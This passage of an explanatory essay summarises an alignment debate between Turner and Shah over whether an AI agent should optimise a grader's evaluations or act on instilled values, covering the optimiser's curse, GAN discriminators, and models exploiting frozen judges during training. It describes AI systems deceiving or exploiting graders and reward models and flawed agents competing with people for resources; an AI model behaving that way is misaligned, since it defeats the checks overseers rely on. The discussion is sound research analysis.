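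The statistical basis of this argument is the optimiser's curse. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and that the grader's errors are independent and standard normal. On average, the plan with the highest grade will then be overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million. Searching more plans raises the winner's grade but not its quality. Turner thinks that a capable planner would face something much worse than random error, because some of the many possible plans would deceive the grader completely.

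Turner considers whether the grader could improve along with the actor, as a discriminator does, and doubts it would help. In his view, even a human-level grader isn't secure against a human-level actor trying to fool it, and making both more intelligent doesn't change that. The GAN evidence is somewhat more encouraging, since co-trained discriminators often keep generators from exploiting them for long periods. But GAN generators don't reason about how their discriminators work, and the discriminators get a continuous supply of correct labels, so this success may not carry over to the systems he has in mind.

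Turner explicitly limits his criticism to how a trained agent makes decisions. He doesn't object to using a grader during training to make an agent care directly about something other than the grader's evaluations. Another participant in the debate illustrated the difference with a simulated robot that learns to do a backflip from human feedback. Once trained, the robot does backflips without having to predict what a person would think of each movement.

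The distinction matters, but it doesn't protect training from a faulty judge. The image generators and language models that exploited frozen judges didn't need to intend it. Each update made high-scoring outputs more likely, and that was enough to find the judges' errors. A developer who uses a reward model to instil honesty could therefore instil whatever trait the reward model wrongly scores as honesty, even if the finished system never considers its own score.

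Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, makes a similar point in reply to Turner's side. He compares the two designs by looking at the whole arrangement of people and AI. If the grader is flawed, an agent that wants high grades will exploit it, and if training instils flawed values, an agent that acts on them directly will pursue things people don't want and may compete with them for resources. Shah asks for a failure story that applies to a grader-optimising agent but has no counterpart for an agent with its own values. He thinks the two designs differ but that it is unclear which is better.

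He also sees an advantage in relying on a grader. If people don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give the highest score to a plan that helps them find out. An agent trained to value diamonds lacks this flexibility because its developers had to choose the goal in advance.

Shah also argued that if everything goes according to plan, the grader has no flaws to find, and that one shouldn't assume perfect values in one design but an imperfect grader in the other. The participant who gave the backflip example replied that he wasn't assuming this. He said that developers of a grader-optimising agent have to build a grader the agent can't exploit and also make the agent care about the grader's evaluations, whereas with direct values they only have to instil the right goal. An agent with that goal has a reason to improve its own judgement about how to reach it,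 while an agent that wants high grades has a reason to look for flaws in the grader.

The history of image generation can't settle which of these agents would be safer, because image generators don't form plans or act on goals. It is more relevant to how either would be trained. Developers who want to give a system direct values still have to tell it during training which behaviour is right. If they can't demonstrate that behaviour or check it with a program, they will probably use a learned judge, and its errors will affect which values the system acquires.
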